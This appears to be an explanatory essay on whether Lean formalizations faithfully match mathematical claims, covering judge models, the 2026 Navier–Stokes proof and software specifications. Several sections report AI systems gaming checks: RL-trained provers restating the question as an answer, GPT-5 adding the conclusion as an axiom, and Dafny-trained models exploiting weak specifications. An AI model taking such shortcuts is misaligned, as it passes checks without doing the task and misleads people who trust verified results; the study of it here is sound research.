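Defining a prime as a number with no divisors except 1 and itself sounds right but makes 1 a prime. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a translator represented a list of numbers as a finite set. Sets ignore repetition, so the problem's condition about the most frequent number no longer made sense.

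Finally, an "answer" can restate the question. Suppose the task is to find all real x with x² = 4, and the prover has to fill in the answer as well as the proof. The expected answer is {−2, 2}, but Lean also accepts this:

```
example : {x : ℝ | x ^ 2 = 4} = {x : ℝ | x ^ 2 = 4} := rfl
```

A prover can answer that the set of solutions is the set of solutions, because the formal task does not require an explicit answer. Lin and colleagues note that models trained by reinforcement learning exploit this shortcut. To block it, the researchers let their own prover propose a new answer only when that answer and all the suggested answers are integers or finite decimals.

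### Statements that compile

A Lean statement compiles if Lean recognizes every name in it and can give every expression a type. This automatic check catches invented library names and comparisons between a matrix and a number, but none of the mistakes above.

To measure how much checking only that a translation compiles misses, Zhang and colleagues gave 227 statements from four university mathematics textbooks to eight translation systems. Two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each translation that compiled with the original and graded it from 0 to 10. A translation passed only if both grades were at least 9. For every system, the share of translations that compiled was higher than the share that passed, by 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points.

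The agent with all its tools had the largest difference. Zhang and colleagues also ran it with some tools switched off, which shows where the difference came from:

| Tools available to GPT-5.2 | Compiled, of 227 | Passed both judges | Compiled but did not pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| Lean's error messages | 203 | 127 | 76 |
| Error messages and search | 189 | 132 | 57 |
| Error messages, search and drafts | 198 | 131 | 67 |

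Error messages nearly tripled the number of translations that passed, but they also led to eight times as many that compiled but didn't pass. An error message means that Lean cannot process the statement, and the model can sometimes remove the error by changing what the statement means. Among runs with error messages, 83 percent of those that took one or two steps produced a translation that passed, compared with 12 percent of those that took 19 or more. Hard statements take more steps, so the repairs are probably not the only cause of the lower pass rate.

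The judges' errors account for some of the difference. Three people reviewed all 67 of the full agent's failures without seeing the grades, and a majority found 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful. After allowing for errors among the translations that passed, Zhang and colleagues estimate that 30 percent of the agent's compiling translations were unfaithful. If a pipeline sent every compiling translation to a prover, much of the prover's work would therefore be on the wrong theorems.

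### Testing a statement by proving things about it

A prover can try to prove the negation of a formal statement. If it succeeds, the formal statement is false, so either the translation or the original claim is wrong. This test would reveal the error in the matrix exercise but not the one in `goldbach_easy`, which is true, though too easy. If the attempt fails, the prover may not be good enough.

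A related test is to try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone. A failed attempt is also inconclusive, but one can often prove the hypotheses consistent by finding an example that satisfies them all, such as n = 4 for Goldbach's conjecture.

Hypotheses can be consistent and still omit part of the problem. One problem asks how many children can share 12 candies if each gets 4. The translation required only that the answer divide 12, so both the correct answer, 3, and the wrong answer, 6, have valid proofs.

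Lin and colleagues turned this into a test. They replaced the answer in the formal statement with a blank and gave a prover several candidate answers. If the problem has only one answer but Lean accepts proofs for two different values, the statement must be unfaithful. Provers normally stop after finding one answer, so the researchers doubled the prover's reward during training when a single proof worked for two or more values.

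The test was tried on competition problems with unique answers, translated by three openly available models. With two trained provers making ten attempts each, Lean accepted at least one answer for 46 percent of the statements and at least two different answers for 5.4 percent. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult American high-school competition, the figures were 20 and 12 percent, so about three in five of the statements with any accepted answer were provably wrong. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger translator, wrote the statements, the test found faulty ones for only 11 of 626 problems, or 1.8 percent.

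These are minimum error rates. A statement can be wrong and still allow only one answer, or allow a second answer that the prover never finds. The test also doesn't apply to claims like Goldbach's conjecture, which have no answer to fill in.

### Comparing two statements

Another approach is to translate the Lean statement back into English and compare the result with the original. Developers use this to filter large collections of translated problems, as Zhang and colleagues describe. It can reveal a missing hypothesis or a reversed implication. However, a translator will probably write `n - 1 + 1` as "n minus 1 plus 1", which reads like ordinary arithmetic, so the comparison would miss the mistake.

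If someone already has a correct formal version, called a reference, a prover can try to show that the new statement and the reference imply each other. This check can accept statements that are worded differently. For instance, "n = 2k + 1 for some k" and "n leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2" look different in Lean but are easy to prove equivalent.

A successful proof is strong evidence if the reference is faithful and the proof uses one statement to derive the other. Without the second condition, two unrelated theorems would count as equivalent once both had proofs. BEq, the version of the test that Zhang and colleagues used, therefore checks that each proof uses the statement it starts from.

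Most new claims have no reference translation to compare against, and the prover may not find a proof even when two statements are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues used 40 expert-confirmed translations of textbook statements as references and compared them with 183 other accepted translations of the same statements. BEq proved 113 pairs equivalent and left the other 70 undecided.

### Judgment by a model

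The remaining option is to ask a model whether the claim and its formal statement mean the same thing. This is the most widely applicable of these tests because it works on any statement and needs no reference. But the model is a learned verifier, so even a proof that a kernel has checked may depend on the model's output for whether the statement is right.

Zhang and colleagues tested their pair of judges on translations by Aristotle, a reasoning system made by the company Harmonic. Three people reviewed 59 of the translations. The majority agreed with the judges' verdict on 54 and found 44 of the 46 translations that the judges had passed (96 percent) to be faithful. That share partly reflects how good Aristotle is. Of the translations that compiled, the reviewers found 47 faithful and only six unfaithful. The judges had passed two of those six, which doesn't suggest a low false-acceptance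 rate, though six cases are too few to estimate it reliably.

Lin and colleagues found a larger set of faulty statements. Across all their runs, Lean accepted two answers for 225 statements, about 6 percent of the total. They showed each of these statements to Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra without mentioning the proofs. Gemini judged 37 faithful (16 percent), and Astra judged 17 faithful (8 percent). Gemini also approved all 17 that Astra approved, so requiring both models to agree would have caught nothing that Astra missed. When told about the two accepted answers, both models changed their verdicts on all 17, but this is weak evidence of better judgment because the question now revealed the problem.

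Judges also reject good translations. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations that compiled. Opus 5.5 reviewed these with access to Lean, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol, and they classified only four as translation errors. This review isn't conclusive, because Opus was partly reviewing its own work and the same procedure had missed about one in six of the errors that human reviewers found in older translations.

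In ten cases, GPT-5.2 had accepted one model's translation and rejected an essentially identical one from the other model. Lean proved nine of these pairs equivalent, so this part of the result doesn't depend on any reviewer. In one pair the two texts were exactly the same, and GPT-5.2 gave one a 10 and the other a 2.

Better translators make a judge's rejections less reliable because fewer of the translations it checks are unfaithful. The same effect makes a judge's approvals more reliable when a prover improves. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10 percent of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10 percent of unfaithful ones. If 30 percent of the translations are unfaithful, 79 percent of its rejections are correct. If 1 percent are unfaithful, only 8 percent of its rejections are correct. Giving the judge more information may not help much. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the Mathlib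 definitions that each translation used, and it still rejected 8 of the 16 previously rejected translations that people had found faithful.

### When the prover also writes the statement

A model that writes both the statement and the proof could make its own task easier by mistranslating the claim. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 do this on 303 logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion in English. The models had to turn the premises into Lean axioms and decide whether the conclusion followed, was contradicted or was uncertain. They invented every term themselves, so no library restricted them.

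When a model wrote everything in one pass, it rarely cheated. It answered "uncertain" on 27 to 43 percent of the problems, and its definite answers were right 94 to 98 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues then told the models which answer to prove, running each problem once for "true" and once for "false". The models usually reported failure when they couldn't prove the answer they were given. Some problems yielded proofs of both answers, but in several cases this was because the problems themselves were faulty. For example, one set of premises stated both that James works in the lab and that he doesn't.

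Pressure had some effect on the models. In one condition, the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. Kim and colleagues had a model classify wrong answers, and it attributed 17 of the 49 given with the hint to unfaithful translations, compared with 12 of the 75 given without it. The numbers are small, but the difference is in the expected direction.

Kim and colleagues also split the task into two stages. In the first, each model only translated the premises and conclusion. In the second, it had to prove the theorem from that translation without changing the axioms. This should have prevented cheating, but the accuracy of definite answers fell to between 70 and 91 percent, and the two models made errors in different places.

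GPT-5 added axioms in the second stage 107 times over three runs of each problem. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms, and its errors were in the first stage. One problem had the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and the conclusion that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were the conclusion, which made the proof trivial. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, couldn't complete the proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, but still answered "uncertain".

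The Lean tool comparator, which checks untrusted proofs, can prevent GPT-5's error by enforcing the ban on new axioms, which was only an instruction in the prompt. It would not catch DeepSeek-R1's error, because that error is in the statement itself. Claude Opus 4.5, the model that Kim and colleagues used to judge faithfulness, also missed it. When they manually checked 50 of the model's verdicts, they found six errors it had missed.

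The result is encouraging for models that are only prompted, though both models date from 2025. It gives little reassurance about models trained with a reward for output that Lean accepts, because they could earn that reward directly by making the statement easier. The restated answer to x² = 4 shows that training can teach this kind of shortcut.

### Auditing the statement instead of the proof

Defenders of formal proof can reply that a person has to read only the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. Goldbach's conjecture can be stated in two lines of Lean, while a proof might take millions. If the statement matches the conjecture and the kernel accepts the proof, the conjecture is true, whether or not the Lean proof follows the argument in any accompanying paper.

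This reply is convincing when the statement uses a few standard definitions. To check `goldbach`, a reader needs to know what Mathlib means by a natural number, "even" and "prime". Many other theorems use these definitions, so a mistake in one would probably have made some familiar fact unprovable. The reader doesn't need to repeat this check for later proofs of the same statement.

Readers can still miss errors in a short statement. One of Aristotle's translations expressed an infinite series with `HasSum`, Mathlib's standard notion of a sum. For real numbers, `HasSum` requires the series to converge absolutely, meaning it still converges when every term is made positive. The textbook didn't assume this. Both model judges and two of the three human reviewers accepted the translation, and a later check in Lean exposed the mistake. The three reviewers, who had graduate training in mathematics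 or computer science, gave the faulty matrix statement scores of 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

Several readers will catch more mistakes than one reader, and a reader who knows Mathlib's conventions will know where to look. These precautions are manageable for a statement of a few lines that matters to many people, but harder to take for thousands of routine translations.

The reply is much weaker when a theorem depends on a long chain of new definitions, as it may in research in a new field or in the specification of a large program. The theorem's final line can be short but depend for its meaning on hundreds of lines that nobody has used before. If a reader has a 99 percent chance of getting each of 50 new definitions right, and the mistakes are independent, the reader has only a 61 percent chance of getting them all right.

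The logic problems are an extreme case, because their terms often have no definition. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" in the conclusion with a relation called `Adores`, which confuses admiring a design with making it. The name has no effect on Lean's check, so the proof would be just as valid if the relation were called `Designed`. Only someone who reads the English can find the error.

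When a term does have a definition, authors can test it by proving simple facts about the term. For `MyPrime`, they might try to prove that 2 and 3 are prime and that 1 and 4 are not. The attempt to prove that 1 is not prime would fail and reveal the mistake, but only if someone thought to include 1.

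## The Navier–Stokes proof of 2026 and what its Lean check covers

A formal proof may differ from the written proof even when the formal statement matches the written theorem. An AI system that formalizes a paper has to translate both the theorem and its proof, and the kernel does not compare the formal proof with the written one. Within a month of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, mathematicians had shown that its written proof and its Lean proof differ.

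### What OpenAI published

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity changes under pressure, friction and outside forces. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Its official description lists four alternative statements to prove. A or B would establish that flows stay smooth, and C or D that some break down. C is about a fluid that fills all of space, and D is about one whose motion repeats periodically in every direction.

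On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced proofs of C and D. Around 10,000 agents at a time, running an unreleased model, had found the argument in 88 hours. A different, less capable model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version.

The written proof, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, is 166 pages long. For any positive viscosity, it constructs a fluid flow that starts at rest and a smooth force that acts on it within a limited region. The flow forms a vortex that gets narrower and faster. The fluid's top speed grows without limit as time approaches 1, though its total kinetic energy stays bounded.

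Any volume-preserving flow satisfies the equations if the force is defined as whatever makes them balance. The hard part is keeping that force smooth while the velocity blows up. The vortex alone would need a force that grows without limit in a ring around its core. The proof therefore adds rapidly oscillating pulses to the flow there, and the momentum they carry cancels the part of the force that would blow up.

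The Lean code is in OpenAI's public repository *NavierStokesAndEuler*. The main theorem for C says that, for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded kinetic energy lasts forever. The theorem for D is the periodic version. The repository has instructions for checking both with comparator.

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned whether a breakdown under an applied force meets the terms of the problem, and took OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of doubt. The objection about the force seems mistaken. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the prize version concerns what can happen when the force is smooth, as OpenAI's is.

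### Three claims about one result

People who say that Lean has verified the Navier–Stokes proof could mean any of these claims:

- The theorem is true.
- The written proof is correct.
- The Lean proof is a translation of the written proof.

The kernel's acceptance supports the theorem if the Lean statement expresses it faithfully. It would also show that the written proof is correct if the Lean proof translated it step by step. Otherwise, the kernel has checked a different argument from the one in the paper.

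OpenAI describes the repository as containing formalizations of "the results presented in" the paper, which leaves open whether the Lean proofs follow the paper's reasoning. The Next Web, however, described it as a formalization of the argument.

The difference matters because mathematicians mostly read proofs to learn methods they can use elsewhere, not just to find out whether a result is true, and they were struggling to learn from this one. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026) that "the paper is not written for humans" and needs serious rewriting before it can help the field. A reader who is stuck on a step wants to know whether the step is hard or wrong, and the Lean check may not rule out an error.

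### A wrong proof that becomes a right one

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) challenge that assumption in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, which appeared online on October 6. They begin with the school-level theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1.

The theorem is true, but GPT-6 Astra was given a wrong proof of it. The proof claims that the polynomial equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are nonnegative. The first claim fails at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1 but the product is −1. The second is also false, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1.

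They asked for a Lean version of this argument that would compile. Astra returned a correct proof, having worked out that the factor that appears twice is x − 1. A Lean proof with the right factors can be as short as this:

```
example (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 := by
  have factored : x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) ^ 2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [factored]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
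```

Someone who saw only the wrong proof and Lean's approval would conclude that the proof was fine.

In another example, the written proof is correct. It shows that if A is a real symmetric matrix, the diagonal entries of A² have a nonnegative sum. The proof changes coordinates so that A is diagonal, then adds up the squares of its diagonal entries. Astra's Lean version skips the change of coordinates and adds up the squares of all the entries of A. The Lean version is arguably a better proof, but it doesn't check whether the original author changed coordinates correctly.

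### Four derivatives or five

Bastounis and colleagues then compared parts of OpenAI's paper with the Lean code and described two mismatches in detail.

One difference between the paper and the Lean proof is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns a smooth function F on a torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined). The lemma gives the function whose rate of change in a certain direction is F, and bounds the size of that function and its first m derivatives. The paper's bound requires control of the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem requires control of the first m + 5.

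The extra derivative comes from the way each proof adds up an infinite series. F is a sum of waves with different frequencies k. Ignoring constants, undoing the derivative can multiply a wave by up to 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives of the answer multiplies it by at most |k|^m. Controlling m + 4 derivatives of F makes the waves shrink at least as fast as 1/(1 + |k|)^(m + 4). The terms that remain are no larger than

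(1 + |k|)^(m + 1) / (1 + |k|)^(m + 4) = 1/(1 + |k|)³

and because the frequencies are two-dimensional, such a series has a finite sum whenever the power is above 2. The Lean proof relies on an auxiliary result that uses the fourth power instead of the third, so it needs one more derivative.

By this calculation, the paper's four derivatives are enough, so the mismatch doesn't point to an error. It doesn't affect the theorem either, because F is smooth and so has derivatives of every order. But Lean has certified only the weaker bound, so a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative version in other work has to check it by hand.

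### Two proofs of a pressure bound

The other mismatch is near the end of the argument. Constructing a flow that blows up is not enough for C, because some other flow might satisfy the equations with the same force and stay smooth. The paper therefore takes two solutions and shows that the difference between their velocities, w, is zero. The proof has to bound a term that involves the difference between the two solutions' pressures at distances of about R from the origin.

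The paper's bound depends on R and on B, which measures the size of w. The Lean bound also depends on A, which measures how steeply w varies. The paper has an inequality that limits B in terms of A, but removing A from the Lean bound would require one that limits A in terms of B.

The proofs also differ in how they show that an operator called the Riesz transform can't make functions much larger. The paper cites a known theorem for one measure of a function's size, called L^(3/2). The Lean proof uses another measure, L², for which the same fact is much easier to prove, but this requires an extra derivative, which is how A enters the bound. Astra may have chosen L² because Lean doesn't accept a citation as a proof. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every moment and the paper's holds at almost every moment.

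The two arguments still have a lot in common. Both use the same kind of cutoff to isolate a region of space, then account for the error from moving the cutoff past the Riesz transform. At this point in the proof, the Lean version looks more like a substantial rewrite than an unrelated discovery.

This example also shows that a true statement can have an unverified proof. If w is zero, both sides of the paper's inequality are zero, so the inequality holds. But the paper uses the inequality to prove that w is zero, so defending the paper's argument this way would be circular.

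According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking. When they directed Astra to each passage and asked for mismatches, it described each mismatch in a little over three minutes. That speed is promising for anyone comparing a long paper with its Lean code, but the prompts named the passage and the suspected problem, so Astra had much less to search than the team did.

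### Why the proofs drift apart

Bastounis and colleagues explain the drift with a simple loop. The AI system starts with a faithful Lean statement and a written proof.

1. It writes a Lean proof, using the written one as a guide.
2. It runs Lean on the result.
3. If Lean accepts the proof, it stops. If not, it revises the proof and runs Lean again.

The loop stops when the Lean proof establishes the statement, without checking whether the proof still follows the author's reasoning. If the written proof is wrong, a faithful translation will never compile, so the loop can end only by finding a different proof. The loop will also tend to end with an easier proof when the written one is right but awkward to formalize.

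OpenAI's announcement gives how long formalization took but not the instructions Astra had, so the loop is a reconstruction. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group, makes it more plausible. The paper describes a system that is supposed to follow the written argument when it builds Lean proofs, and reports that the system sometimes departs from that argument. To illustrate, suppose a proof needs a number at least as large as both A and B, neither of which is negative. An author would choose the larger of the two, but the system might choose A + B + 1, because Lean's automatic arithmetic handles sums easily.

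Chen and colleagues recommend letting agents adapt the original construction. They are right if the goal is to learn whether the theorem is true, because a simpler proof is easier to find and just as conclusive. But each change leaves less evidence that the paper's own proof is correct.

One possible remedy is to translate the finished Lean proof back into English. Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody would then have to check the translation and compare its reasoning with the original paper. The objection is weaker if the translation replaces the paper, because the comparison is then unnecessary.

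A more modest remedy would be to give every lemma in the paper a faithful Lean counterpart. The kernel would then have shown every lemma to be true, even where the paper and the Lean proof used different arguments to get from one lemma to the next. Lemma 8.6 would have failed this test. OpenAI could have fixed the mismatch by changing a 4 to a 5 in the paper and adjusting whatever depended on it, or by proving the sharper bound in Lean.

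### What the mismatches leave standing

Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. A disclaimer in their introduction limits their claims to mistranslation, and they do not say the written proof is wrong. They conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other.

The formalization gives some evidence for the original argument, though no guarantee, whereas Bastounis and colleagues write that it "may offer no confidence" in that argument. Any proof of a false theorem contains a mistake, and the Lean check makes it very unlikely that the theorem is false. The check also covers any lemma that the paper and the Lean version share. The two mismatches don't show how many lemmas they share, and Bastounis and colleagues suspect that there are more mismatches. From a preliminary look, they also expect to find substantial ones in OpenAI's companion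 proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's explanation that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Hansen similarly thinks that the Lean code contains a genuine solution that differs from the one in the paper. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the theorem has two arguments in its favour, but the kernel has checked only the one in the Lean code, so that check doesn't support the written proof.

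Human checking of the written proof was slower than the Lean check, and Deutschlandfunk Nova reported in October that independent researchers were still checking the proof. At a Royal Society meeting on October 29, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a prominent Lean user, complained that AI labs are doing only one part of the job.

### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

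Bastounis and colleagues also have a theorem about the limits of automatic translation. It builds on an imaginary textbook whose author picks a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients, defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, and sets r = 1/(n + 1). The author then remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if n does. Suppose p is x₁ + x₂ − n. Then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 solve p = 0 for every n, so no n qualifies and the number the textbook discusses doesn't exist. A Lean translation can hide this. Mathlib's function `sInf` returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. With that default, r becomes 1, the identity becomes 4 = 4, and Lean accepts it.

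A faithful translator would have to notice the problem. The theorem is that when the equation has nine or more unknowns x₁, …, x_k, no algorithm can always tell whether n exists, even with the help of a machine that solves the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no computer program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop.

Deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in natural numbers is, in general, as hard as the halting problem. Testing a single n can therefore be that hard, and the translator has to know whether any n passes. A machine that could test each n instantly would find one that passes if it existed, but would otherwise search forever, and the theorem shows that no cleverer method always works. Definitions with more layers of "for every" and "there is" make the question harder still, with no upper limit. Bastounis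 and colleagues call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem" in this sense.

The slogan is stronger than the theorem, which only rules out a translator that gives the right answer for every text on an infinite list. Particular texts may still be easy to translate, and the case of x₁ + x₂ − n took one line to settle. Mathematicians have known a similar result for decades. No algorithm can decide for every statement whether it has a proof, yet people still find proofs, and a kernel checks them in minutes.

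A translator can also decline to translate the textbook until it has proved that n exists. It will then never make this mistake, though it will reject some texts that it could have translated. Lean supports this approach with the function `Nat.find`, which, unlike `sInf`, requires a proof that a suitable number exists. Alternatively, the translator can begin the statement with "if such an n exists, then", without knowing whether it does. Many readers would accept this translation, since it only makes the author's assumption explicit, although Bastounis and colleagues hold that a text about an undefined number has no faithful translation.

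To audit the Navier–Stokes theorem, people have to compare a few formal statements with the official problem. To audit the paper, they have to compare its lemmas with the Lean code, as Bastounis and colleagues did for two of its estimates. This work is slow, but it doesn't require a universal translator, and the theorem about such translators gives no reason to think it impossible.

In spring 2026 Meta said it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems checking most of the translations for faithfulness. One Lean user examined a book in which Meta counted 56 percent of the target statements as formalized, and judged that none of them was accurate.

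### The October releases

In October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts. According to Business Standard, they cover 372 families of results and include solutions to hundreds of open questions. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI published Lean versions of many, but not all, of the proofs and said it would add more.

Chen and colleagues found that 22 of the collection's 121 problems in theoretical computer science lacked a complete Lean verification, and their own system has since finished three of those. For the remaining 19, a reader who wants to know whether the theorem is true still has to rely on the written proof. For the other 99, Lean supports the theorem, but the Navier–Stokes case is a reason not to assume that it also supports the manuscript. At two weeks of expert attention per manuscript, the time the first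 mismatch took, the work would take one team about 28 years.

On October 26 OpenAI announced three more results, according to Hindustan Times. One proves the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. The conjecture is about the space needed to turn a needle around. Another disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast an algorithm can solve a certain problem. OpenAI released the model's output for both so that experts could start working on them.

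The remaining result concerns Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework beneath much of particle physics, and is related to another of the Millennium problems. OpenAI says its model has proved that the theory exists, meaning that it has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, people outside the committee can't read the proof or compare it with a formal version.

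## Which AI outputs can be formally specified

A mathematician can compare a Lean theorem with the theorem in a paper because both are definite claims. Many other AI outputs are harder to specify exactly. Before a kernel can check such an output, somebody has to write down precisely what it must satisfy.

| Output | What someone must write first | What a proof can certify | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
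| A proof of Goldbach's conjecture | A formal statement, using a library of definitions | The theorem | Whether the statement matches the conjecture |
| A program that sorts a list | A specification, and a model of the programming language and machine | That the program meets the specification | Whether the specification asks for enough, and whether the model fits the real machine |
| "This car can stop within 25 metres" | A model of the car and the road | That the distance follows from the model | Whether the model is accurate |
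| A summary of a patient's notes, or advice to change jobs | A definition of a good summary or good advice, on which people don't agree | Details such as sums and exact quotations | Whether the summary is fair or the advice is good |

### Mathematics and its library

Mathematics suits formal proof best because a theorem depends only on its definitions and axioms. But Mathlib lacks many of the definitions that current research uses.

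Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, measured how much is missing. They took the 207 papers that the *Annals*, one of the top journals in pure mathematics, published between 2020 and mid-2026, and rated how hard it would be to state each paper's main theorem in Lean. Only 40 got the easiest rating, which means that Mathlib already had every definition. Thirty got the hardest, which means that writing the definitions would be a major research project. Over ten months, the team wrote 50 of the statements by hand. Some fields did much better than others (a paper can belong to several):

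| Field | Papers | Main theorem stated in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics | 13 | 8 |
| Number theory | 50 | 20 |
| Algebraic geometry | 54 | 8 |
| Partial differential equations | 29 | 2 |
| Topological groups and Lie groups | 16 | 0 |

The team started with the easiest statements and didn't finish them, so more than 50 can be stated formally. They found that theorems in other subjects, including symplectic geometry, Riemannian geometry and Lie theory, were often "essentially impossible to even state right now".

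Once a formal statement exists, AI systems can often prove it. The 50 statements went onto a public leaderboard without proofs on August 17, 2026, and by October 2 people had used AI systems to produce accepted proofs of 40. The theorems already had published proofs, so the systems didn't have to discover them. Their success had little to do with how easy a theorem was to state. They proved all 11 theorems rated second-easiest to state but only 28 of the 36 rated easiest. Several theorems about finite groups are easy to state, but their proofs rely on a classification that takes more than ten thousand pages and that nobody has formalized.

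Mathlib's gaps also close over time. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) audited one version of the library and found no form of the central limit theorem, the basic result that averages of many independent measurements follow a bell curve. Mathlib had one by October 2026. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) argued that mathematicians were producing new mathematics faster than Mathlib could absorb it, and that AI translation might let the library catch up. But AI systems would then be writing definitions as well as proofs, and people would have to review the definitions. *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of how well models build missing theory, notes that code can pass the kernel's checks without being good enough to include in a shared library.

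### What a formal proof costs

In 2005 Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took a person a forty-hour week. John D. Cook starts from that figure in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026). He supposes that a page of research takes 20 times as much work, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper has 166 pages, so

40 × 20 × 166 = 132,800 person-hours.

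OpenAI reported 17 hours. The ratio is about 7,800 to 1, which Cook rounds up to four orders of magnitude.

Cook's number counts hours of labour, while OpenAI's measures elapsed time. OpenAI didn't say how many copies of GPT-6 Astra ran at once, and a thousand copies would have done 17,000 hours of machine work. The factor of 20 is also a guess, and a factor of 5 would cut the estimate to 33,200 hours. OpenAI gave no separate price for the formalization. A reader commenting under Cook's post put it at one or two million dollars, without a source, and estimated that paying people for 132,800 hours would cost about ten times as much, which is still a large saving but far less than 7,800-fold.

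The comparison also omits the work that came before and after. Astra could build on Mathlib, which has 588 contributors according to the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics*. People still had to check that the final statement matched the prize problem. The Lean proof also departs from the paper, so the 17 hours were spent proving the theorem, while Cook's estimate is for formalizing the paper's own 166 pages.

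Other projects have published their costs. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues at Meta used about 30,000 AI agents to translate a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages in a week, for around $100,000 (*Automatic Textbook Formalization*, 2026). That is about $200 a page. Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated that a page would take forty hours, which makes the cost about $5 for each of those hours. The team chose a book that needed little beyond what Mathlib already had, so a book on symplectic geometry would probably cost more. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a cost of $13,681 at list prices for seven research papers, or just under $2,000 a paper. Its developers paid only about $1,200 in total because they had flat-rate subscriptions. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) reports a cost of $20,206 for a subject from quantum physics.

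These prices cover running the models but not human checking. *EconCSLib* (2026), a library of results from economics and computer science, had 20 complete and four partial translations of papers by July 2026, totaling nearly a million lines of Lean. An AI audit judged the translations faithful, but people had checked them only sparsely, and the developers describe this unfinished human work as the expensive part. It is risky to skip, since AI audits found mistakes in 11 of Browning and colleagues' 50 statements even after the team had written and reviewed them by hand.

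### A sorting program that doesn't sort

For software, the specification is where a user is most likely to go wrong. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers and requires only that the output be in order. This program qualifies:

```
def mySort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (mySort xs) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
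```

The theorem states that each number in the output is no larger than any number after it. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list, so the theorem holds because there are no numbers to compare.

The user also needs to require that the output be a rearrangement of the input, which in Lean is `List.Perm (mySort xs) xs`. Requiring only that the output be as long as the input would rule out the empty list, but a program could still turn [3, 1, 2] into [0, 0, 0]. A list of numbers has only one sorted rearrangement, so a proof that the output is sorted and is a rearrangement of the input determines what the program returns.

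A specification for sorting doesn't limit how long the program takes. A program that tried every rearrangement until it found the right one would meet the same specification, and a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 billion billion rearrangements. A user who cares about speed, memory or secrecy has to specify those too.

Training can teach a model to exploit such gaps. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes rewarding models for programs that passed the checker of Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification. The success rate rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent, but Tan found that models were exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. After Tan removed vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its attempts, the rate rose from 9.7 to 31.1 percent. Because the tasks were different,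 comparing the two final rates doesn't show how many of the earlier successes relied on weak specifications, but the 31.1 percent is probably a better guide to what the model had learned.

### Proving things about Rust programs in Lean

`mySort` is written in Lean, where natural numbers can be as large as memory allows. Most software is written in other languages and uses fixed-size numbers, so a proof about it needs a model of how the language behaves. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to get such a model for Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors.

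1. An AI agent writes a Rust solution to a problem from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises, and the solution has to pass a set of tests.
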